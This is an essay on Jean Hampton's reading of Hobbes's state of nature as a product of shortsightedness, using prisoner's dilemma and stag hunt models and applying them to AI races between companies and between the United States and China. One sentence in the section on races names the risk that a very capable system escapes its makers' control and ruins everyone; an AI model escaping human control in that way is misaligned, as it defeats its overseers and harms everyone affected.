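# Hobbesian war as shortsightedness, and whether AI races rest on miscalculation

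## Two explanations of Hobbes's war, and the question they raise about AI

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people who live without a government live in a war "of every man against every man". Scholars still disagree about why he thought so. Many hold that the war follows from good reasoning in a bad situation. The philosopher Jean Hampton proposed in 1986 that it follows largely from bad reasoning, because many people undervalue the long-term gains from cooperating, which gives everyone else grounds to fear them. A similar disagreement is possible about advanced AI. Companies and states compete to build it even though some of their leaders think it could be catastrophic for everyone. They may keep going because they have made a mistake, or because each is right to continue as long as the others do.

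### The state of nature

Hobbes lived through the collapse of English government into civil war. In his state of nature, nobody has both the recognised authority to settle disputes and the power to enforce the settlement, so each person decides alone what they need and whom to fear. Hobbes thought people were roughly equal because the weakest can kill the strongest by plotting or with helpers, so one victory doesn't make anyone safe for good. War, in his sense, lasts as long as people know that others are ready to fight and have no assurance to the contrary, even when nobody is fighting. He compared it to bad weather, which is a tendency to rain over many days rather than a single shower. People farm and build little under those conditions, since others may take what they produce.

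Hobbes named three causes of quarrel. Competition makes people attack for gain, diffidence (distrust) for safety, and glory for reputation.

Hobbes wanted to show that people should submit to a sovereign with undivided and unlimited power. He needs the war because few would accept such a ruler as an escape from a tolerable life. The war must also have a cause that a state can remove, as lecture notes from Pomona College point out. A state can reduce your fear of your neighbour, but if people were simply evil, a government would not change that, and their evil would be no argument for having one. Madness would not work as a cause either. Plata Pineda (2016), in *Jean Hampton’s Interpretation of Conflict in Thomas Hobbes’ State of Nature*, reports Hampton's argument that the people who start the war must later see the point of peace and agree on a ruler, and it is hard to see how mad people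 would do that. So the war has to break out among people who want to live and can reason at least moderately well.

### Three accounts of the war

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy* gives three explanations of why such people would fight and leaves the choice between them open.

According to the rationality account, war breaks out without anyone making a mistake. Two neighbours may both prefer to be left alone, but each knows that whoever strikes first has the advantage of surprise, and that the other knows this too and may strike out of fear. Hobbes wrote that a person in this position has no way to secure himself "so reasonable as anticipation", by which he meant striking first. John Rawls and David Gauthier both read the state of nature this way, according to *Unravelling into war* (Schaefer and Sohn, 2021).

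On the passions account, people fight because pride, envy and above all the desire for glory overrule their calmer judgement. They fight over "a word, a smile, a different opinion", and those who want peace arm themselves against the proud. According to Plata Pineda, Hampton found this explanation mainly in Hobbes's earlier books and thought Hobbes had moved away from it by the time he wrote *Leviathan*.

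The shortsightedness account is Hampton's own. In it, people care about their long-term interest but misjudge it, so they cheat or attack for a gain today and lose the larger gain from years of peaceful dealing. Prudent people see the larger gain and will cooperate if others are likely to, but they often cannot tell who is shortsighted, so they fight too. Hampton calls them "legitimately fearful", a phrase Zenzinger quotes in *Critical Notice*, his review of her book. Hampton thought her account had an advantage over the rationality account in explaining how the war ends, and asked how reason could get people out of the war if it had got them into it. Schaefer and Sohn object that on her reading violence breaks out only when foolish people are involved, which Hobbes seems never to say.

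The two explanations suggest different ways to stop a war or a race. Teaching people better or showing them the facts may stop those who fight because of an error, but people who reason correctly in a bad situation will carry on until someone changes the payoffs. A sovereign changes them by punishing whoever strikes first, which makes striking first worth less and waiting less dangerous.

Zenzinger notes, however, that in Hampton's argument, shortsightedness is a fixed disposition that teaching will not remove. If he is right, even a war caused by error might need an enforcer to end it. The claim that instruction would cure a conflict caused by error therefore needs its own evidence.

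### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Game theorists describe such situations with a table showing what each party gets from each combination of choices. The best known is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher tested at the RAND Corporation in 1950 by having two colleagues play a hundred rounds. The version below uses Schaefer and Sohn's dollar amounts. The first number in each cell goes to A and the second to B. "Defect" means attack, cheat or race, depending on the situation.

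| | B cooperates | B defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by defecting and only 2 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. So A should defect whatever B does, and the same goes for B. They end up with 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating. Each player needs to know only their own payoffs to reach this conclusion, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) observes, so better information about the other side would not change what either player does.

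The stag hunt, or assurance game, takes its name from hunters who can bring down a stag only together, while each can catch a hare alone. Rivier University's *Making Good Choices*, a textbook on practical reasoning, has a more familiar example: group work that succeeds only if everyone pitches in. Moehler (2009), in *Why Hobbes' State of Nature is Best Modeled by an Assurance Game*, uses these payoffs:

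| | B cooperates | B defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A cooperates** | 4, 4 | −2, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, −2 | 0, 0 |

Now A does best to cooperate if B cooperates (4 against 3) and to defect if B defects (0 against −2), so mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable. A's best choice depends on the probability *p* that B will cooperate. Cooperating brings A 4*p* − 2(1 − *p*) on average and defecting brings 3*p*. The two are equal when *p* is 2/3, which is the required trust of this game. Someone who is 60 percent sure of a neighbour's restraint therefore does better to attack, even though both neighbours would prefer peace and neither has miscalculated.

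Moehler thinks this is the game Hobbes describes. Schaefer and Sohn reply that it cannot capture Hobbes's whole argument, since he meant to prove that war must come, and the game also allows peace. Choosing a game doesn't settle which account is right either. Lecture slides from the University of Warwick (2015) use the assurance game to illustrate the passions account, while Moehler uses it for people who reason well.

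Both tables describe a single encounter. In a repeated game, the same parties meet many times, so each can retaliate later for a betrayal now. How much this matters to them depends on the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that measures the value of a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now. At 0.9, ten dollars next round are worth nine now. A low discount factor can represent impatience or a high chance that there will be no next round. The mathematician John Nash pointed out in his comments on Flood and Dresher's work that the two are equivalent.

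Suppose both players of the prisoner's dilemma above follow a grim rule: cooperate until the other defects, then defect forever. A player who defects first gains 1 at once (3 instead of 2) and loses 1 in every later round (1 instead of 2). With a discount factor *d*, the later losses together are worth *d*/(1 − *d*) today, which is more than 1 when *d* is above one half. At 0.9 the losses come to 9, and cooperating is clearly better. At 0.3 they come to about 0.43, and the player defects. Shortsightedness can therefore make cooperation seem worse than defection to a person who would do better by cooperating.

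Repetition does not guarantee peace, even among patient players. If everyone knows which round is the last, nobody has a reason to cooperate in it, so nobody has a reason to cooperate in the round before it either, and so on back to the first. If there is no known last round, it is still stable for everyone to defect every time, because nobody gains by being the only one to cooperate.

### Races between companies and between states

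In an AI race, developers advance their systems faster than they would without rivals, and accept risks they would otherwise avoid. The most serious is that a very capable system escapes its makers' control and ruins everyone, including whoever built it first.

AI companies race for profit and position. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", which meant slowing the growth of AI's capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon voiced support. The obstacle, according to Fudenberg and Koh, is that a firm may refuse to hold back because it expects its competitors to carry on without it.

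States race for power, and writers on the subject mostly mean the United States and China. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, quote the American Enterprise Institute's warning that if the United States stopped alone it would "hand an enormous advantage to China". *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes the case for racing as a claim that the situation is a prisoner's dilemma, and disputes it: racing, on its argument, is not in a racer's own interest. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work.)

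Hobbes himself used states as an example. Kings, he wrote, are always "in the state and posture of gladiators", with their weapons pointed and their eyes on one another. He did not think this made their subjects miserable, because the forts and garrisons that kings maintain against each other also protect their subjects' industry. That is little reassurance with AI, because a loss of control would affect the subjects too. Companies in a single country are in a better position than Hobbes's kings because they already live under a common power that could bind them all at once, while the United States and China have no such power over them.

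### Four possible errors

A developer who races may mistakenly treat the present contest as the only one and ignore what restraint now would bring in later dealings. This mistake differs from impatience, because an impatient developer knows there will be later rounds but does not care about them, and so has no false belief to correct.

States can also misjudge the danger. Roussel and colleagues stress that states act on the danger they perceive rather than the actual danger, so a government that underestimates the harm from losing control may race where a better-informed one would stop. Because nobody can know in advance whether a particular system will escape, a "true" belief about the danger can only mean a well-founded probability.

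A developer may also misjudge its rival's aims, thinking the rival would press on alone when it would stop if it could be sure the developer would too. Even a developer that reads its rival's intentions correctly can misjudge the rival's strength, including how close behind it is. Roussel and colleagues distinguish this capability gap from the winner's advantage, which is how much the lead would be worth. Both count as strength here because both affect what a rival could do to whoever falls behind. Strength is easy to misjudge because, as Fudenberg and Koh note, firms often keep their most capable systems private for a time. In their model, a longer delay makes restraint harder to sustain. Glory, as Hobbes describes it, may be another source of error about strength. Plata Pineda reports Hampton's suggestion that the desire for glory leads people to overrate their chances of victory, which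 gives their neighbours one more reason to distrust them.

Any of these errors can also hold a race back. A government that exaggerates the danger, or trusts a rival that is secretly cheating, may stay out of a race that accurate beliefs would lead it to join. To show that a race rests on miscalculation, one therefore has to know both that the racers hold false beliefs and what they would do without those beliefs.

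### The true-belief test

The true-belief test is a thought experiment for judging whether a race rests on miscalculation. It keeps the payoffs and everyone's powers the same, but supposes that all the parties' beliefs are true and that each knows the others' beliefs are true. The question is whether they would still race.

If the competitors would keep racing even without mistaken beliefs, the cause is structural, as in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and the remedy is to change the payoffs or set up an enforcer. If they would stop, the race rested on error, and correcting the error might end it. If either outcome could persist, the problem is trust, as in the stag hunt, where each side will stop if it is confident that the other will, and otherwise keep racing. During such a race, each side is right to believe that its rival will keep racing, because the rival holds the same belief and acts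 on it, so both can stay stuck without making a mistake.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms watch each other's progress and neither misjudges anything. When the risk of disaster is low, racing is the only equilibrium (an outcome in which neither firm gains by changing course alone). At intermediate risk, both racing and pacing are equilibria. When the risk is high, only pacing is an equilibrium, so two firms racing at that level of risk would have to be misjudging something.

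Applied to Hobbes, the test only partly supports Hampton's explanation. If people are no longer shortsighted, and everyone knows that everyone else is prudent, peace becomes possible. But permanent war is still stable in the repeated game, so strictly speaking this is the third result. To say that error alone caused the war, one has to add the plausible assumption that prudent people who recognise each other as prudent would find their way to peace.

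Ignorance is different from error but can have the same effect. The people in Schaefer and Sohn's model know exactly how many others would defect no matter what, but they cannot tell which kind of person they have just met. In the main example, if one person in a hundred is an unconditional defector, nobody cooperates, even though nobody believes anything false. If people could see each other's type, up to 98 percent of encounters could be peaceful. The test must therefore require true beliefs about the actual rival, not just correct odds about rivals in general. By that standard, most pairs in this example face a problem of trust, because two people who each know the other is willing to cooperate can still both attack if each expects the other to attack.

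## What Hobbes wrote about foresight and fear

Some passages in Hobbes's *De Cive* (published in Latin in 1642) and *Leviathan* (1651) support Hampton's account, and others count against it. The passages concern different acts, such as attacking a stranger, breaking a promise to a partner or rebelling against a king. An error that explains one of these acts need not explain the others.

### How the war begins

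Hobbes explains the outbreak of war in chapter 13 of *Leviathan*. People of roughly equal ability have roughly equal hopes of getting what they want, and when two of them want something they cannot both have, they become enemies. Eggers (2011), in *Hobbes and game theory revisited*, points out that Hobbes considers it realistic, not conceited, for someone to think they could beat a neighbour of about the same strength. They need not be greedy either, since Hobbes says such people mainly want to survive.

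The danger of attack then makes "anticipation" reasonable. By this Hobbes means that people try to master as many others as possible, by force or trickery, until nobody is left who is strong enough to be a threat. He says this is no more than self-preservation requires. He adds that some people enjoy conquest and carry it further than their safety demands. Others "would be glad to be at ease within modest bounds", but they would not last long if they only defended themselves, so they have to expand too.

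Hampton can accept much of this, because her prudent people also fight out of justified fear, but her account differs over whom they fear. The aggressors Hobbes describes in this chapter take pleasure in conquest, which is a desire, not a mistake about the future. Eggers also notes that Hobbes introduces them with the word "Also", as a further reason for striking first, which means that striking first would be reasonable even without them. He concludes that the war in *Leviathan* does not depend on people misjudging their desires, the means of satisfying them, or their situation. Hampton's shortsighted person misjudges the situation by treating one encounter in a long series as the only one.

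However, Eggers's argument works only if people sometimes need the same goods to survive and cannot share them. He has to supply this premise himself, because Hobbes does not explicitly say that goods are scarce. Eggers thinks local or temporary shortages would be enough. Insecurity would make these shortages worse, because people who expect to lose a harvest have little reason to plant one.

Foresight can even make the competition fiercer. In chapter 11, Hobbes writes that a person wants more than a single enjoyment and tries "to assure for ever the way of his future desire". Piirimäe (2006), in *The Explanation of Conflict in Hobbes's Leviathan*, explains that this leads to trouble because Hobbes understands power as relative, so a person's power protects their future only if it exceeds their rivals' power. Even someone satisfied with their present life must therefore acquire more to keep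 it. A person who never thought about tomorrow would have less reason to compete. The passage in chapter 11 also leaves room for error, since Hobbes says that people pursue their future good in different ways partly because they disagree about what will produce it.

### Going first, and the reply to the Foole

Hobbes's "laws of nature" are rules for staying alive that people can discover by reason. They include seeking peace where there is hope of it, giving up one's right to everything if others will do the same, and keeping covenants, which are promises that at least one side will carry out later.

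In chapter 14, Hobbes says that "any reasonable suspicion" voids a covenant if neither side has yet performed and no power stands over them both. Whoever performs first "does but betray himself to his enemy", because words are too weak to restrain other people's ambition, avarice and anger. But the suspicion must rest on something new, since a fear that did not stop someone from making a promise cannot excuse them from keeping it. In chapter 15, he also warns that a person who was modest and kept every promise where nobody else did would "make himself a prey to others". The laws of nature therefore always oblige people to want peace, but oblige them to act on that wish only when it is safe.

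All this concerns the person who has to perform first, and Hobbes argues differently when the other party has already performed. The Foole, a character he borrows from the Psalms, holds that there is no such thing as justice and that reason permits a man to break a covenant whenever doing so benefits him. The Foole's strongest case is a prize, such as a kingdom, so large that the winner can ignore "the power of other men".

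Hobbes asks in his reply whether it is reasonable to break faith when the other party has already performed, or when a power can enforce the promise. He sets aside promises where neither side has any security. He argues that we should judge an act by what the person acting could foresee, so a lucky outcome does not make a reckless act wise. In a state of war nobody can survive without allies. A person who thinks it reasonable to deceive allies can join or stay in an alliance only if the others fail to see what he is like, and he cannot reasonably count on that mistake. Hobbes says much the same about seizing a kingdom. A rebel has no good reason to expect success, and if he succeeded, he would teach others to do the same to him.

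Hobbes's reply to the Foole is the part of *Leviathan* that best fits Hampton's reading. Hobbes treats breaking a covenant as a miscalculation, in which a person takes an immediate benefit and loses the protection that would have kept him alive. But the Foole may care a great deal about the future and simply overrate his chances of getting away with the breach. An AI developer that expected a permanent lead over everyone else would be making the Foole's argument, and Hobbes's answer would depend on whether the developer had good reason to expect that lead.

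The reply does not show that two strangers can start to cooperate. The philosopher David Gauthier argued in 1988 that if it is rational to perform second, it is also rational to perform first, because the first performance will bring about the second. Piirimäe objects that Hobbes never drew this conclusion, and the passages about becoming a prey support the objection. A person can be sure that they will keep an agreement, and even believe that keeping agreements is in everyone's interest, without being sure that a stranger will keep theirs.

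### Present profit in *De Cive*

Hampton's most direct evidence comes from the earlier book, *De Cive*. In chapter 3, article 27, Hobbes says that most people's "perverse desire of present profit" makes them unlikely to observe the laws of nature. If a few humbler people did observe them, they would get "a more certain quick destruction" instead of peace. This passage contains nearly all of the shortsightedness account, though one detail fits less well. Hobbes says that the majority break these laws although they acknowledge them, which sounds as much like weakness of will as false belief. Telling such people about the benefits of peace might not change what they do.

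The stronger phrase, "irrational appetite", is in article 32, where Hobbes says it makes people "greedily prefer the present good" to the future. He is explaining there why people who all praise the virtues still disagree about which actions are virtuous. Each of them, he says, calls whatever pleases him virtue. Plata Pineda reproduces Hampton's quotation with article 32 first and article 27 after an ellipsis, which makes the irrational appetite seem to be Hobbes's explanation of why people break the laws of nature. In *De Cive* itself, article 27 comes first, and Hobbes is discussing something else by article 32.

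Hampton has some grounds for connecting shortsightedness to war, because Hobbes says in article 31 that people remain at war as long as they measure good and evil by their various present appetites. But the problem he describes there is mainly that their appetites differ. He also says that everyone living in the state of war easily sees that it is bad and that peace is good, which would be odd if most of them failed to appreciate the benefits of peace.

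The first chapter of *De Cive*, which also circulates in English as *Philosophical Elements of a True Citizen*, mentions two other kinds of error. Hobbes says that people who have not "tasted the miseries" of living without society do not know its benefits and so do not care for it. They undervalue cooperation from inexperience, and living through a war would presumably teach them better. Hobbes also compares two people who are both willing to hurt others. One has to defend himself and his goods. The other is vain, and his "false esteem" of his own strength leads him to violence.

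When Hobbes reworked this material for *Leviathan*, he left out both remarks Hampton quotes. He still warns in chapter 15 that someone who keeps the laws when others don't becomes their prey, but he no longer attributes this to most people's desire for present profit. He still says that war lasts while each person's appetite is the measure of good and evil, but he changes "present appetites", the phrase in *De Cive*, to "private appetite". He also drops the sentence about irrational appetite. He may only have been shortening the argument. Still, anyone who wants to read shortsightedness into chapter 13 of *Leviathan* has to take it from *De Cive*, where Hobbes stated it more openly.

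### Why Hampton rejects the other two accounts

Besides citing these quotations, Hampton argues that neither of the older explanations of the war is consistent with the rest of Hobbes's argument.

Her objection to the rationality account, as Plata Pineda sets it out, is a dilemma. If defection is the best choice whatever the other person does, then it is also the best choice for someone whose partner has already performed. In that case the Foole is right, and the laws of nature give nobody in the state of nature a reason to cooperate. If the Foole is wrong, because people deal with one another repeatedly and do better in the long run by keeping their word, then reasonable people should cooperate, there should be no general war, and nobody needs a sovereign.

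Some writers have tried to explain why cooperation would fail by supposing that people's dealings come to an end. If everyone knows which round is the last, cooperation can unravel backwards from it. Hampton replies that people in the state of nature could not know how many dealings they would have, let alone know that everyone else knew it too.

Hampton thinks the passions account has the opposite weakness. Pride will certainly start some fights, but according to Piirimäe, she argues that it could produce a general war only if an implausibly large share of people were ruled by passion. Hobbes did not think so many were, and if they were, it would also be hard to see how they could take his advice and set up a sovereign.

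Hampton's own account avoids both problems. It is in people's interest to keep covenants with others who will keep theirs, so the Foole is wrong, but war breaks out because so many people fail to see this. The laws of nature become hypothetical imperatives, instructions that hold for anyone who wants a certain end. Here the end is survival, and the instruction is to cooperate when there is evidence that the other person will too. Glory remains a secondary cause of fighting.

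It is less clear that shortsighted people could set up a sovereign. In chapter 17, Hobbes says that people submit to a government out of "the foresight of their own preservation", but Hampton's majority lacks foresight. A defender of the shortsightedness account could answer that people need little foresight to see the misery they already live in. Article 31 of *De Cive* supports that answer. But people ruled by pride could see the same misery, so the answer also helps the passions account.

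Hobbes may not have needed to explain how people could escape the war. Eggers argues that he was addressing people who already had a government and only had to show them that no reasonable person would want to lose it. Hobbes admitted that most states began with conquest, and in *De Cive* he called the natural war perpetual by its own nature. Hoekstra (2007), in *Hobbes on the Natural Condition of Mankind*, also thinks that Hobbes wrote mainly to frighten existing citizens into obedience. If they are right, an account of the war is not flawed just because it leaves people unable to reason their way out, and Hampton's objection to the passions account is much weaker. Her point about the Foole still holds, because an account on which cheating is always advantageous contradicts what Hobbes says about the person who performs second.

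### Gauthier's later view

Gauthier, whose earlier work supports the rationality account, found a way to keep the reply to the Foole without relying on shortsightedness. In a 1988 essay that Piirimäe quotes, he wrote that people in the state of nature seem to face a prisoner's dilemma but really do not. He argued that an agreement to keep the peace would be rational, but that the passions subvert it.

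Gauthier did not explain how they do this, and Piirimäe offers a mechanism. He begins with a stag hunt and supposes that the players also care about eminence, a term he takes from the political theorist Michael Taylor for the difference between one's own payoff and the other person's. If *α* is the weight a person puts on eminence, the value of an outcome is (1 − *α*) times their own payoff plus *α* times the difference. With a weight of one half, the values change as follows:

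| Outcome for A | A's payoff | B's payoff | Value to A when *α* = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both cooperate | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| A alone defects | 3 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Both defect | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| A alone cooperates | 1 | 3 | −0.5 |

A used to prefer mutual cooperation to defecting alone, by 4 to 3. Now defecting alone is worth 2.5 to A and mutual cooperation only 2, because A enjoys being ahead. A still prefers mutual defection to cooperating alone, so defection is now A's better choice whatever B does, and the stag hunt has become a prisoner's dilemma.

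In this example the change happens once *α* is above one third. The threshold is the gain from cooperating rather than defecting when the other side cooperates (4 − 3), divided by the loss from cooperating alone rather than together (4 − 1). Piirimäe thinks that Hobbes's view implies a smaller gain and a larger loss. With payoffs of 3.5 for defecting alone and 0.5 for cooperating alone, *α* only has to be above one seventh. He admits that any such numbers are conjecture.

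This mechanism turns Gauthier's apparent dilemma into a real one. Two people who both want to be ahead of each other would keep fighting even if all their beliefs were true, so by the true-belief test their war would be structural. If pride instead gave them a false idea of their own strength, as in the passage from *De Cive*, true beliefs might stop the fighting. Hobbes describes both kinds of pride. Piirimäe adds that an ordinary concern for reputation is not irrational in Hobbes's view, since putting up with insults makes a person look weak and therefore more likely to be attacked.

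### How much an interpreter may repair

Piirimäe's main complaint is that Hampton's theory is not Hobbes's. Piirimäe says Hampton set out to reconstruct what Hobbes thought, but then decided that his account of conflict "fails us" and needed to be "fixed", and ended by telling readers what he "meant to say". Gregory Kavka also rebuilt the argument with modern tools, but he at least called the result "Hobbesian" and did not present it as Hobbes's own. Hampton is cautious about the texts, writing only that Hobbes "may even have been confusedly trying to present it himself". Piirimäe thinks her account is unnecessary, partly because the stakes in the state of nature are too high for people to teach one another to cooperate.

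One can reply that everyone who works on this argument repairs it somewhere, as Eggers does by adding a shortage of goods and Piirimäe by adding payoffs and a weight for eminence. It seems fairer to judge a reconstruction by how many passages it reconciles and how few it has to explain away. Hampton does well by that standard on covenants, because she can explain why it is a mistake to break faith with someone who has kept it, why it is dangerous to be the first to perform, and how the laws of nature can be eternal but not always require action.

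Hampton's shortsightedness account fits less well with what Hobbes wrote about the origins of the war. Chapter 13 names three causes of quarrel, and poor foresight is not one of them. In chapter 17, Hobbes gives six reasons why people, unlike bees and ants, cannot live together without a government. For example, people compete for honour, many think they could govern better than those in charge, and some are skilled enough with words to make good look like evil, or to make either seem larger or smaller than it is. The last of these examples involves misjudgement, but none of the six reasons is that people care too little about the future. Hampton herself uses much of this list as evidence for the passions account, in a passage that Plata Pineda quotes.

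Hoekstra advises against looking for a single cause because he thinks Hobbes deliberately offered more explanations than he needed. People who all wanted gain would end up at war, and so would people who all wanted safety or all wanted glory. A mixed population would get there sooner, because the timid would have more to fear. Readers can therefore disagree with Hobbes about human nature and still have to accept his conclusion. Hobbes called these three only the "principal" causes, so shortsightedness could be another. But the war would not depend on it, because on Hoekstra's reading Hobbes wanted to show that even people who reason, most of them with moderate aims, would end up at war.

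### Taxes and rebellion

Hobbes's best-known remark about foresight comes at the end of chapter 18 of *Leviathan*. Having listed the sovereign's powers, he answers the complaint that subjects will be miserable under them. Every form of government has some inconvenience, he says, but the worst of it is hardly noticeable beside a civil war. People do not see this because they look at their burdens through the "multiplying glasses" of their passions and self-love, which make every small payment seem a great grievance. They lack "prospective glasses", or telescopes, that would show them the distant miseries the payments prevent.

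The passage is the plainest description of shortsightedness in *Leviathan*. The telescopes stand for Hobbes's remedy, moral and civil science, which people can learn, whereas the shortsightedness in Hampton's argument is a fixed disposition. But the people Hobbes is criticising already have a sovereign and resent paying for one, so their mistake cannot explain why people who had never lived under a government would fight.

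Shortsightedness can explain how people might lose the government they have. Hobbes counted civil war as an example of the natural condition, and Hoekstra remarks that such a condition is better described as coming after politics than before it. A civil war can begin with subjects who undervalue a distant benefit, or with a rebel who reasons like the Foole. Hampton therefore has good support in the text on breach of covenant and rebellion. To explain how war first breaks out among people with no common power, Hobbes relies on competition, reasonable fear and pride, and says much less about foresight. If he is right, teaching people to look further ahead would do more to preserve an existing agreement than to bring about a first one between rivals who have no security against each other.

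## How a shortsighted minority can bring on war

Hampton has to make cooperation reasonable enough that people could eventually agree on a ruler, but rare enough that they need one. Repeated dealings make cooperation reasonable, but they can also make rulers look unnecessary. Taylor recalls in *The Possibility of Cooperation* that a study of the repeated prisoner's dilemma was central to his earlier argument against the view that rational people need a state in order to cooperate. Hampton accepts that patient people could cooperate in such a game, so her model has to show how shortsighted people could stop them.

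### Two kinds of shortsighted people

In Hampton's model, neighbours in the state of nature deal with one another repeatedly, without knowing which dealing will be the last. Each dealing on its own is a prisoner's dilemma. Haji (1989), in *The "Inescapable" Prisoner's Dilemma*, gives the example of two ranchers, Larry and Mo, who live among bandits and promise to defend each other. When bandits attack Larry's cattle, Mo would do best that day by staying at home. But raids are common, and if Mo stays at home, he can expect to face the next one alone. If both ranchers understand this, they will keep the pact.

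Hampton thinks people can go wrong here in two ways. Some don't notice that the dealings will recur, or can't work out what that is worth. Others notice, but decide that dealing with the same partner again is "too remote" a prospect to matter. Zenzinger, who credits the terms to Ann Cudd, calls people who miss the repetition "cognitively short-sighted" and people who discount the future too heavily "affectively short-sighted". Both groups treat each dealing as if it were the only one, so they defect.

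Only cognitive shortsightedness clearly involves a false belief that facts could correct. Hampton's phrase "too remote" could describe impatience, but it also fits someone who thinks he will probably never deal with the same partner again, and he could be right.

In the summary of her argument that Haji quotes, Hampton says prudent people have reason to fear that a partner might be shortsighted, or that a prudent partner might mistake them for shortsighted and defect in self-defence. Two prudent people can therefore end up fighting each other.

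Hampton thinks these fears will stop a prudent person from cooperating when betrayal would bring crippling losses, and often when the losses would be smaller. In the most dangerous cases, she allows that people may either weigh each outcome by its probability or follow the maximin rule, choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. But a person who follows maximin will defect in a prisoner's dilemma however trustworthy the neighbours are, because the worst outcome of cooperating is always to be exploited. Her argument is more interesting if prudent people weigh the probabilities, because then it matters how many people are shortsighted.

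### When patience is enough

Game theorists label the four payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma with letters. *T* (temptation) goes to a player who defects while the other cooperates, *R* (reward) to each player when both cooperate, *P* (punishment) to each when both defect, and *S* (sucker) to a player who cooperates while the other defects. *T* is the largest, followed by *R*, *P* and *S*.

Suppose a partner follows the grim rule, so that one defection ends cooperation for good. A person with discount factor *d* who always cooperates gets *R* in every round, and the whole series is worth *R*/(1 − *d*) today. A person who defects gets *T* once and *P* in every later round, which is worth *T* + *dP*/(1 − *d*). Cooperating is at least as good when

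*R*/(1 − *d*) ≥ *T* + *dP*/(1 − *d*).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *d* gives *R* ≥ (1 − *d*)*T* + *dP*, and rearranging gives

*d* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

The numerator is what a defector gains today, and the denominator is that gain plus *R* − *P*, the amount a defector loses in each later round. With *T* = 5, *R* = 3, *P* = 1 and *S* = 0, the discount factor has to be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. Someone with a discount factor of 0.9 gets 30 by cooperating and 14 by defecting.

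*S* does not appear in the condition, because a partner who follows the grim rule never betrays anyone first. *S* matters a great deal once the partner might be shortsighted.

### How fear spreads

Suppose Mo is prudent, with a discount factor of 0.9, and meets a stranger. Some strangers always defect, and the rest follow the grim rule. Over the whole future, Mo can expect these totals:

| | Stranger follows the grim rule | Stranger always defects |
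| --- | --- | --- |
| **Mo follows the grim rule** | 30 | 9 |
| **Mo always defects** | 14 | 10 |

If the stranger is prudent, Mo gains 16 by starting with cooperation. If the stranger always defects, Mo loses only 1, because he defends himself after the first betrayal. Let *x* be the share of people who are shortsighted and always defect. Mo should start by cooperating as long as 16(1 − *x*) is at least *x*, or until *x* exceeds 16/17, about 94 percent.

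That can happen in a small enough group. Hampton relies on Robert Axelrod, who argued that cooperative strategies can do better than uncooperative ones, but Zenzinger points out that Axelrod also found populations in which cooperative strategies do worse. His example has three people who always defect and one who plays tit for tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. If each plays ten rounds with each of the others at the payoffs above, the tit-for-tat player scores 27 and the defectors score 34 each. The tit-for-tat player loses a little to each defector in the first round and has no other cooperator to play with to make up the loss.

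Mo has so little to lose that he even has reason to try teaching a shortsighted neighbour to cooperate. If Mo cooperates once, and the neighbour betrays him but then learns to cooperate, Mo gets nothing in that round and 3 in every round after. This is worth 27, compared with 10 from mutual defection. Trying is worthwhile if the neighbour has more than a one-in-eighteen chance of learning.

These numbers make betrayal a minor loss, but in the state of nature it could kill Mo. Suppose the payoff from being exploited once, *S*, is −100 and everything else stays the same. The 9 in the table becomes −91, so Mo now loses 101 by trusting the wrong person. He should cooperate only if *x* is no more than 16/117, or about 14 percent. Teaching is no longer worthwhile, because even a neighbour who was certain to learn could never make up for the first betrayal.

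A shortsighted minority can therefore bring on general war, but only if the first betrayal is nearly fatal, or at least very harmful. With these payoffs, the limit falls to one half when *S* is −15. Mo then loses as much from a single betrayal as he would gain, over the whole future, by cooperating with a faithful partner instead of cheating him.

Hobbes's people may well be in that position, since even the weakest of them can kill. Schaefer and Sohn discuss a 2015 model by Hun Chung in which a tiny share of aggressors is enough to cause war if people value their lives highly enough. They object that Hobbes thought this value was limited, since he wrote that great pain may lead people to "number death among the goods". If the value of life has a limit, war requires some minimum share of aggressors, though perhaps a small one.

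Fear can also spread from one prudent person to another if some are more patient than others. Suppose again that anyone who is betrayed loses 100, and that 10 percent of people are shortsighted, 10 percent have a discount factor of 0.8 and the remaining 80 percent have one of 0.9. The most patient people will cooperate if up to 14 percent of people defect, so they would still cooperate if only the shortsighted defected. But people with a discount factor of 0.8 will cooperate only if no more than about 6 percent defect. They therefore defect too, which raises the share of defectors to 20 percent. The most patient people then defect as well, and everyone is at war even though 90 percent of them are prudent.

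When only two parties face each other, as two states might in an AI race, *x* is the probability that the rival will defect whatever happens. A state that put *x* at 20 percent when its evidence supported 5 percent might race by mistake. If its evidence did support 20 percent, it would have reasoned correctly, even if the rival was in fact prudent.

Haji thinks Hampton contradicts herself. Hampton says that many dealings in the state of nature, perhaps most, are repeated dilemmas in which it is in people's interest to cooperate. She also says that prudent people are often right not to cooperate. The calculation above suggests that she can hold both views. The dilemma is still repeated when the other player is shortsighted, but the best way to play it changes. She should have said that it is in people's interest to cooperate with partners who are likely enough to cooperate back.

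It is still awkward for Hampton that, once the war is general, the shortsighted are right to fight, even though their reason for fighting is mistaken. If someone explained the long-term benefits of peace to one of them, he could understand and still keep fighting, because his neighbours would be fighting too. Correcting the error would end such a war only if it changed enough people's minds and the others knew that it had.

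### Who would set up the sovereign

In Hampton's account, people have to agree on a ruler to end their war, and Zenzinger doubts that they could. Hampton answers part of this doubt. Suppose X and Y have already picked Z as ruler and are deciding whether to submit. If Y submits and X does not, X faces two people acting together, which is worse than facing two who are also at odds with each other. If Y does not submit, X is still better off with Z as an ally than alone. So X should submit whatever Y does, and Zenzinger grants that even a shortsighted person would.

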